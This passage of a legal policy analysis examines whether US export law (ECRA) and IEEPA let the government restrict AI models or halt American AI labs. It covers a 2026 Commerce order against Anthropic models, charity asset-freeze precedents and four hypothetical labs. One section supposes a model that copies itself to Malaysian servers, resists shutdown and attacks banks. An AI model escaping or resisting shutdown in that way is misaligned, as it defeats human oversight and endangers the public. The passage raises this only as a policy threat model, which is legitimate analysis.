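Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations, which carry it out. These cover "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products and technology that also have military uses. He cited two provisions, both of which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
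- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service in certain countries will get the item.

Commerce gives this kind of notice in an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public rule or comment period, and Commerce does not normally publish the letter. The department has often used such letters to stop American firms from sending chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The article calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

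The order's breadth is also a legal weakness, because a fear of Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify a license requirement for a hospital in Canada. Commerce could answer that it is hard to tell who is behind an online account, but Lutnick did not make that argument or explain which military uses he had in mind.

### Deemed exports, and whether using a model is one

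If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, a chipmaker in Oregon may need a license to show certain designs to an Indian engineer who works there on a temporary visa.

For a deemed export, the company must "release" technology or source code to the foreign person. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with a model's weights probably receives the technology. But if a Brazilian programmer in Chicago types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers or its cloud provider's, and the programmer sees only an answer. Anthropic probably has not released the model to the programmer or exported it to Brazil.

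Commerce's own past statements suggest that it does not have power over the remote use of software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that using software remotely on someone else's servers is not an export. In a 2016 rule, it said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Members of Congress seem to have understood the law the same way, since the Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce power over remote use.

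The government could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that a user can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the program to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. The possibility of distillation therefore probably doesn't make giving a foreign national access to a model a deemed export either.

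The other reply, which Rozenshtein raised, is that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks, and a user plainly receives the answer. This seems the better argument, but it fits the June order poorly because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, even for harmless uses such as help with a recipe. To defend that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute between the two sides.

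If Commerce had restricted only the weights, Anthropic would have had to deny some foreign employees access to them, but every user could have kept using Fable 5. The global shutdown therefore depended on restricting more than the weights, which was the weakest part of the government's legal position.

### When IEEPA carried the export regulations

Before ECRA, the main statute on dual-use exports was the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress wrote it to expire unless renewed, and several times failed to agree on a renewal in time. Each time, the president declared an emergency under IEEPA and ordered Commerce to keep applying the regulations. This happened briefly in the 1980s, then from 1990 to 1993 and from 1994 to 2000. The longest period began in August 2001, when George W. Bush declared an emergency over foreign access to American technology, and lasted until Congress passed ECRA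 in August 2018.

For about 25 years in all, IEEPA supported a licensing system for much of American industry. It also supported the deemed-export rule, so presidents used IEEPA to control whom an American company could show its own technology to, even inside its US offices. This is one of the most helpful precedents for someone arguing for a halt, because AI labs also employ many foreign researchers and treat their methods as valuable technology.

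But the precedent has limits. Under the deemed-export rule, a company needed a license to share technology with a foreign engineer, but the engineer's American colleagues could keep working. Presidents were also continuing a system that Congress had designed and repeatedly renewed. A court would more readily find that Congress accepted that continuation than that it accepted a new power to close an American research project.

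One of the Harvard Law Review essay's objections to using IEEPA against Fable 5 is that the 2019 supply-chain emergency was aimed at imports. The history also weakens that objection. Bush's 2001 emergency concerned American technology going to foreigners, which is much closer to what worried Lutnick, and presidents kept renewing it after ECRA passed. A president could try to rely on that emergency, or declare a new one in a day.

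### Why export law was the easier tool

The two laws ask different things of the government.

| | IEEPA | ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The president must declare one and report to Congress | None needed |
| Threat | Must come wholly or substantially from abroad | No such general condition, though the provisions Lutnick cited concern national security and foreign military intelligence |
| Foreign connection | For the main power, a foreign interest in the property | An export, a later transfer abroad, or a release to a foreign person in the United States |
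| Information | Exempts informational materials | No matching exception in the statute, though the regulations exempt published technology and software |
| Challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act | Possible against an agency, as in the TikTok case | Largely excluded by Congress |

In June, the government could have met several of IEEPA's conditions. A French customer's subscription is a contract in which a foreign national has an interest, and Chinese military intelligence is a foreign threat. The main obstacle would have been the exception for informational materials. Courts relied on it to block the TikTok bans in 2020, and a chatbot's answers look more like protected information than antivirus software does. The government might have argued for the Justice Department's narrow reading of the exception, which no court has adopted.

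By using ECRA, Commerce avoided both that fight and formally involving the president, since Lutnick could sign the letter himself. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

Commerce may have acted faster than ECRA allows. The section that allows interim controls on emerging technologies also sets up an interagency process, with public comment, for identifying those technologies. Kessler's testimony suggests that no interagency review took place before the letter. A company could argue that Commerce cannot control a technology as emerging until it has been formally identified as such. But ECRA excludes most claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the company would probably have to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers or violated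 the Constitution.

ECRA is easier to use than IEEPA but covers less. The phrase "transfer (in-country)" in Lutnick's letter refers, under the regulations, to a transfer within a foreign country, such as one German company passing an item to another, not to dealings between Americans. ECRA gives Commerce no general power to stop an American from using an American product at home. IEEPA's main clause does cover "use", so a president who wanted to stop training might still turn to it, despite its extra conditions.

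### How far the order reached

The case supports part of the argument for a halt, because an order about foreign users did take a model away from Americans. But it had that effect because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, which companies can fix. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Once a lab has that information, it can comply with the same order by blocking foreigners and continuing to serve Americans. Access would probably be easiest to restore for business customers with known staff.

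The order also did not stop training. Lutnick required a license for exports and transfers, which do not include an American engineer running a training job in an American data center. Anthropic trained its new classifier while the order was in force. The company's foreign employees lost access to both models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. If Commerce imposed a similar requirement on a model still in training, a lab with many foreign researchers might slow down a great deal, but it could continue with its American staff.

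No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was legal. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA, and it also invoked IEEPA, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported. Legion also claimed that the models or their answers were informational materials. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, which gave the government a reason to argue that the case was moot.

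So the order is a much stronger precedent for what the government can do in practice than for what the law allows. A company that expects to lose customers every day has a strong reason to accept terms quickly, even if it thinks it would eventually win in court. Anthropic also had to consider its wider relations with the administration, since the Pentagon had separately labeled it a supply-chain risk under other laws.

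### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary review

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models. He did not cite IEEPA or any other particular statute. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and cyber defense. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

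Trump's order includes a clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Lutnick's license requirement probably did not legally contradict that clause, though it appears to. The clause keeps agencies from using that section as a source of licensing power. Another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and Lutnick relied on one of those.

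The letter nevertheless made the review seem less voluntary. On June 26, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch but said it was limiting access at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not "optimal". The administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

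OpenAI's case is in one way closer to a domestic restriction than Anthropic's, because the limited release kept most Americans from using the models for about twelve days. Officials do not seem to have issued any legal order. OpenAI may have agreed to the limited release partly for its own reasons, but it had just seen an order take two of Anthropic's models offline. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know his bureau has ways to restrict their models if they skip the voluntary review.

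Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does alone. He worries mainly about favoritism. A president could let one company release a model while holding back a competitor's, or give political allies early access, without outsiders knowing why. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

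The review has much the same effect as "licensing," but a developer that skips it breaks no published rule. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Commerce's threat is also weaker against a model that only Americans use, because export controls would not cover it. That limit does little to help the largest labs, which sell worldwide.

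The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some companies had seen it, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to release the text. At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed separate voluntary commitments on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The review framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) again described a "de facto" licensing system, this time in Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which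 models the framework covered, or whether it stopped American companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

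## Four hypothetical orders to halt an American AI lab

Unlike the export controls behind Lutnick's June 2026 letter, IEEPA covers what Americans do with property inside the United States, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in it. The most detailed court rulings on that condition come from cases involving American charities whose money the Treasury froze after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

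### How little foreign interest has been enough

The Treasury defines both property and an interest in property very broadly. Its terrorism sanctions rules, in the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2013), define an interest in property as "an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". In a guide to the Cuba embargo, OFAC (2012) said that property includes "present, future, or contingent" interests and that practically everything banks do every day involves property.

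Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad, challenged this approach. In December 2001 the Treasury froze all the charity's assets while investigating whether it supported terrorism, and in October 2002 the Treasury formally listed it as a terrorist organization. Global Relief argued that no foreigner could have an interest in its assets, because it was an American corporation and owned everything in its accounts.

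Judge Easterbrook (2002), in *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill*, agreed that the charity was American and legally owned its assets. But he held that IEEPA also covers property that a foreigner benefits from without owning. He imagined Osama bin Laden putting his fortune into an Illinois trust, with an American bank as trustee and instructions to buy weapons for al-Qaeda. The bank would own the money, but al-Qaeda would still have an interest in it. Easterbrook concluded that foreigners likewise had an interest in Global Relief's money, because the charity spent it abroad for the benefit of non-citizens.

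This standard is very easy to meet. By the same reasoning, refugees in Jordan have an interest in the bank account of a Chicago charity that buys them blankets. But Easterbrook added that a foreign interest does not automatically justify a freeze, and he left the terrorism evidence to the lower court. Judge Richard Cudahy, who agreed with the result, warned that the idea of an interest might be "tenuous" in some cases. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003 (Department of Justice, 2003).

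The Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, argued more narrowly that a foreign interest had to be one a court would enforce. Judge Sentelle rejected this in *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. Ashcroft* (2003) because the words "any interest" set no limit. The interest in this case belonged to Hamas, the Palestinian group that the United States lists as a terrorist organization. There was evidence that Hamas officials had given the charity money and that the charity raised funds for Hamas in the United States, and Hamas did not need a legal right to any of this money.

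In both cases the Treasury claimed that the money was helping the foreign enemy it wanted to stop. If so, the same facts helped to show both a foreign threat and a foreign interest. A president who wanted to halt an AI lab would often need different facts to show each.

### Warrants and notice

Two later cases limited how the Treasury could freeze an American organization's assets. They did not narrow the definition of a foreign interest.

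KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, opened in 2002, after the Treasury had shut down Global Relief and Holy Land. In February 2006 the Treasury froze the charity's assets, including about $1 million in bank accounts, during an investigation. The alleged foreign connection was again support for Hamas, partly through gifts to Hamas-affiliated groups in the West Bank and Lebanon. KindHearts accepted that the government has a general power to freeze assets while it investigates, but argued that the Treasury had used that power unconstitutionally.

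The judge agreed in *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2009). He held that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment because it meaningfully interfered with the charity's possession of its property, so the Treasury should have obtained a warrant based on probable cause. He also found that the Treasury had given the charity too little notice of the accusations. But the charity did not get its money back at once. In a second ruling in the case, in 2010, the judge let the government try to show probable cause after the fact. The two sides later settled without any admission of wrongdoing, according to the Charity & Security Network, which follows such cases for nonprofit groups.

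The other case concerned the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation in Oregon, whose assets the Treasury froze in February 2004. Its foreign connections were two Saudi founders, one of whom was still on its board, and a much larger Saudi charity of the same name. In 2000 the Oregon charity had sent the Saudi one more than $150,000 from an Egyptian donor, which it said was for humanitarian relief in Chechnya. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), Judge Graber upheld the decision to list the Oregon charity as a terrorist organization but held that the Treasury needed a warrant to freeze its assets. The Treasury had also failed to give adequate notice, according to Georgetown Law's summary. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to the Charity & Security Network.

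Graber's court covers California, where several leading AI labs are based. If the Treasury froze one lab's assets, the lab could demand to see a warrant. But she limited her ruling to freezes that the Treasury orders against American organizations in the United States, and left open whether a warrant is needed when the president names the target in an executive order. If an order only banned training, the lab would argue that losing the use of its computers was a seizure, while the government would call the ban ordinary regulation.

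The charities' cases also show that a freeze can last for years. KindHearts had been without its money for three and a half years when it won, although it did not sue until October 2008. For more than two years the Treasury refused to let it pay its lawyers from the frozen accounts, and then allowed $7,000 each for two lawyers at trial. The judge found that the Treasury had arbitrarily limited the charity's access to its own funds. An AI lab would probably sue within days, as TikTok did. If the freeze were illegal, the lab could seek compensation, which Easterbrook mentioned as a remedy for Global Relief. A lab's losses would be far larger than a charity's, which might make officials more cautious.

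### The four labs

Suppose four American companies each train AI models on their own computing cluster in Texas. The president declares a new emergency and orders each company to stop using its cluster for training.

| Lab | Foreign links | Threat the president names |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-controlled lab | Chinese citizens in Shanghai own 60 percent and choose the board | Beijing could order the owners to hand over the models |
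| Lab with a Singaporean investor | A Singaporean state fund owns 8 percent and has no board seat | Foreign hackers could use the models |
| Lab with foreign business | Foreign customers and staff, and chips made in Taiwan | Foreign military intelligence could use the models |
| All-American lab | None | Chinese hackers could steal the models, or Chinese labs could win a race to build better ones |

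### The Chinese-controlled lab

This order would be the easiest to defend. The threat is foreign because Beijing could give the owners instructions. Commerce applied the same reasoning to Moscow when it banned Kaspersky's antivirus software. The owners have an interest in their shares, and probably also in the cluster, because they decide what it does and receive most of the profits. The lab's Texas address would not protect it, just as an Illinois charter did not protect Global Relief. Courts have also accepted this kind of link for branches. In Sentelle (2007), the Treasury had frozen the assets of a Missouri charity because it was the American branch of a foreign terrorist group.

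The president could "prohibit" the use of the cluster. It would be faster to "block", or freeze, everything the lab owns during an investigation, a power that Congress added in October 2001. Nobody could then sell the lab electricity or pay its engineers without the Treasury's permission, so training would soon stop.

If the owners sold the lab to Americans, the new owners could reasonably ask to restart the same training run. But a freeze would also cover the owners' shares, so they could not sell without permission, and a president who wanted to close the lab could refuse to give it. A court might object to that refusal, as Judge Nichols did when Commerce disregarded a possible sale of TikTok.

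The result could change if the owners lived in Texas as permanent residents. Treasury's investment rule and the Justice Department's data rule would treat them as US persons. But they would still be Chinese nationals, and IEEPA's main clause has no exception for permanent residents, so a president could write a new order that covered them. It would be harder, though, to show that they were a foreign threat, especially if they had lived in the United States for decades.

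### The lab with a Singaporean investor

In this case, the threat comes from foreign hackers, while the foreign interest belongs to the Singaporean fund, which is harmless and has no connection to them. IEEPA's wording does not clearly rule out an order on these facts, because it requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest but does not expressly require both to involve the same foreigner.

There is some precedent for the foreign interest and the threat coming from different countries. In the Justice Department's resale term for German buyers of Americans' data, the interest is German and the threat is Chinese. But that term addresses a way the data could get from Germany to China. Stopping the lab's training because a Singaporean fund owns some shares would not close any route between the fund and the hackers. IEEPA lets the president use its powers only to deal with the declared threat,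 so the lab could argue that the fund was an excuse.

The lab would also dispute whether the fund has any interest in the cluster. The fund owns shares in the company, and Easterbrook himself noted that a corporation is legally separate from its investors. The government would answer that the fund has an indirect interest because it receives a share of whatever the cluster earns. The Treasury's definition, read literally, covers that interest.

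The lab could find a better reply in Easterbrook's reasoning than in the definition. He looked at how property "could be controlled and used", and a fund with an 8 percent stake and no board seat controls very little. He also explained that the Supreme Court had treated Americans' legal claims against Iran differently from Iranian property because the claims would raise money for use inside the United States. Most of the lab's earnings would also go to Americans. A court would probably find a foreign interest in the shares but hesitate to extend it to the whole cluster.

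The president could certainly freeze the shares, cancel the fund's voting rights or stop it from investing more, but none of these measures would stop the lab from training. The Treasury usually treats a whole company as frozen if people on its sanctions lists own at least half of it. If they own less, it freezes only their stake.

If the president banned training anyway, the lab could find an American to buy the fund out. At a valuation of $50 billion, the stake would cost $4 billion. A large lab could probably find the money, and the order would then lose its legal basis. A publicly traded lab would have more trouble removing foreign owners, because foreigners could buy its shares every day. But the same is true of almost any large American company, and a claim of power that broad would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

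### The lab with foreign customers, staff and chips

The threat here resembles the one Lutnick named in June. It is foreign if hostile intelligence services are likely to use the models. The foreign interests are smaller and more scattered.

A French hospital that subscribes to the lab's model has an interest in its contract. The president could "prohibit" the subscription or "regulate" it, for instance by requiring safety tests before foreign sales, as the Institute for Law & AI suggested. Even these orders might be illegal if the model's answers count as informational materials. To halt training, the government would have to argue that the hospital also has an indirect interest in the cluster that runs the model. That argument would also give any foreign customer of an American business an interest in the property used to serve them.

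An Indian engineer on a temporary visa has an employment contract and perhaps some stock. The president could restrict the contract, as the Justice Department's rule restricts some jobs that give foreigners access to Americans' data. The engineer's stock raises the same question as the Singaporean fund's, on a much smaller scale.

The lab could comply, at some cost, by closing foreign accounts and giving sensitive work to its American staff, who could keep training.

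The lab would find it much harder to give up its chips. Many of the most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and replacing an entire cluster could take years. If a foreign-made chip satisfied the foreign-interest requirement, the president would have a foreign link that the lab could not quickly remove.

### Whether a chipmaker keeps an interest in a sold chip

A chip's foreign manufacturer ordinarily has no claim on it by the time an American lab switches it on. A Taiwanese factory, for example, might make the chip for an American designer, which pays for it and sells it to the lab. Patents don't change this, because the Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that selling a product ends the seller's patent rights in that item, even if the sale takes place abroad.

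A foreign interest can survive in some arrangements:

- A foreign bank that financed the purchase may have a claim on the chips until the lab repays the loan.
- A foreign company that leases chips to the lab still owns them.
- A foreign software company may license a program that the cluster needs, and keep the rights to the program.

In each case the lab could remove the interest by repaying the loan, buying the chips or changing the software.

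The government's most ambitious argument would draw on the Cuba embargo. Under OFAC's guide, Americans may not deal in property in which Cuba "has or has had any interest". The embargo rests on the older Trading with the Enemy Act, whose clause on foreign property has almost the same wording as IEEPA's. If a past interest is enough under IEEPA too, the president can still control a chip long after the Taiwanese factory that made it has been paid.

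This reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, which covers property in which a foreigner "has" an interest. The reading makes practical sense for an embargo, because a Cuban cigar would otherwise become legal as soon as a Canadian shop bought it. If applied to everything from Taiwan, it would cover most of the phones and laptops in the United States.

The president would have a stronger legal case for blocking chips that have not yet arrived. A foreign seller that still owns the chips clearly has an interest in them, and IEEPA lets the president prohibit "importation". Such an order could keep the lab from building a bigger cluster next year, but the lab could continue training on the chips it already had and buy any that were made and sold in the United States without a foreign interest.

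### The all-American lab

Chinese hackers would count as the foreign threat, but the president could "prohibit" only the use of property in which a foreign party has an interest, and this lab has no such property.

The government's best answer would come from the Global Relief case, where Easterbrook wrote that IEEPA gives the president the means to control assets that "could be used by enemy aliens". Taken out of context, that sentence would cover the lab, because China's army could certainly use a stolen model.

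In context, Easterbrook's reasoning does not go that far. He was explaining why a foreigner can have an interest in property without legally owning it. His example was a trust that already existed to serve al-Qaeda, and Global Relief was already spending its money abroad. The possibility that an enemy could use an American airliner or a stock of vaccine does not alone give the enemy an interest in either. If hackers stole the model, the president could forbid Americans to deal in the stolen copy, but the lab would still own the original.

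A race with Chinese labs would be an even weaker basis for an order. China's progress in AI may be a foreign threat, but it gives China no interest in a Texas cluster. The president would also have to explain how stopping the American lab would deal with the threat, since Chinese labs could carry on. The president might argue that competition pushes every lab to take risks, and that an American halt would make an international agreement easier. A judge might defer to the president on that point, but the order would still lack the required foreign interest.

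This lab has no foreign link to remove, so it could comply with the order only by stopping development. The president would have almost no basis for such an order under IEEPA's main clause.

### A danger that begins in the United States

Many supporters of a halt are less worried about theft than about losing control of a model. An American lab might train a system that copies itself to other computers and resists shutdown. IEEPA would apply only if this threat had its "source" in substantial part outside the United States.

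While the model is still in Texas, the threat it poses almost certainly does not count as foreign, even if it might harm people in other countries, because the requirement concerns where a threat comes from, not where it does damage. The president could point out that a foreign terrorist group might use the model to build a weapon. That threat would be at least partly foreign, but it is a different danger from a model that acts on its own.

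The answer is less clear once the model has escaped. If it copies itself to rented servers in Malaysia and attacks American banks from there, the president could argue that much of the threat now comes from abroad. The existing cyber emergency might cover the attacks, because the order declaring it, as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, refers to activities "originating from" outside the country as well as those directed by people there. The lab would answer that the attacks still originate in Texas, even though the model now runs in Malaysia.

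The president's reading seems reasonable for an order against the Malaysian servers, because a foreign company owns them and so has an interest in them. The president could forbid American firms to pay that company or sell it services, which might help contain the model. Stopping the lab in Texas from training its next model would require a further argument, because the Malaysian company has no interest in the lab's cluster. The president also couldn't use this argument before the model escaped, when a halt would do the most good.

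Judges might decline to review even a doubtful finding of a foreign threat. The lab's main protection would then be the foreign-interest requirement.

### The argument for a broad reading

Supporters of a halt can start with the word "any", which two appeals courts refused to limit. Congress also covered property "in which" a foreigner has an interest, which includes much more than property a foreigner owns.

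They can add that judges have given the Treasury wide freedom. Sentelle quoted an earlier ruling that the Treasury may choose its own definition of property interests, "subject to deferential judicial review". *Loper Bright* has since ended most deference of this kind, but the Supreme Court made room for cases in which Congress has asked an agency to define a term, as Sentelle had found it did in IEEPA. He also let the Treasury rely on hearsay and on classified evidence that Holy Land could not see. Some scholars whom Casey and colleagues cite believe that courts and Congress have made IEEPA a source of nearly unchecked economic power, much like the law it replaced.

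A lab could accept the Treasury's definition and still win. The Treasury froze everything the charities owned on the theory that all of it served foreigners. The courts did not hold that a foreign interest in one contract or block of shares extends to everything else a company owns. Much of their deference concerned facts, such as whether Holy Land had funded Hamas, while whether a French subscription creates an interest in a Texas cluster is mainly a question of law. Even a definition that Congress invited has to stay within the statute. The charity rulings also came more than twenty years before the tariff decision, in which several justices were wary of broad words in IEEPA.

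### The argument for a narrow reading

Opponents of a halt can cite IEEPA's legislative history. The House Committee on International Relations' report on the bill, *Trading with the Enemy Act* (1977), describes the bill's purpose as redefining the president's power over "international economic transactions". The committee wanted the new peacetime powers to be narrower than the old ones, and it left out the power to regulate purely domestic transactions. The Senate committee said the same.

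The House report also gives an example of what Congress wanted to prevent. In August 1941 Franklin Roosevelt used the 1917 act to control consumer credit and fight inflation. The act covered transactions involving "banking institutions", and Roosevelt's order counted shops that sold durable goods on credit as such institutions. The committee thought this went beyond the law, although Congress approved it afterward. An order that treats a Texas data center as foreign property because a French hospital pays for a subscription would stretch a statute's words in a similar way.

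The government would reply that judges apply the text of a law rather than what a committee hoped it would do. The House Committee on International Relations knew that the old act covered property in which a foreigner had "any interest", because its report quoted those words. Congress then put the same words into IEEPA, when it could have written a stricter test.

But the old act had separate clauses for banking and for foreign property, and Roosevelt used the banking clause for both the 1933 bank holiday and the 1941 credit controls. Congress could therefore keep the foreign-property clause without expecting it to give presidents control of domestic business. This is probably the best answer to the argument from the word "any".

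Even if no large AI lab is purely domestic, the committees wrote about domestic transactions, not domestic companies. A lab's sale to a hospital in France is a foreign transaction, but training a model with American engineers on chips the lab owns in Texas may still be a domestic one.
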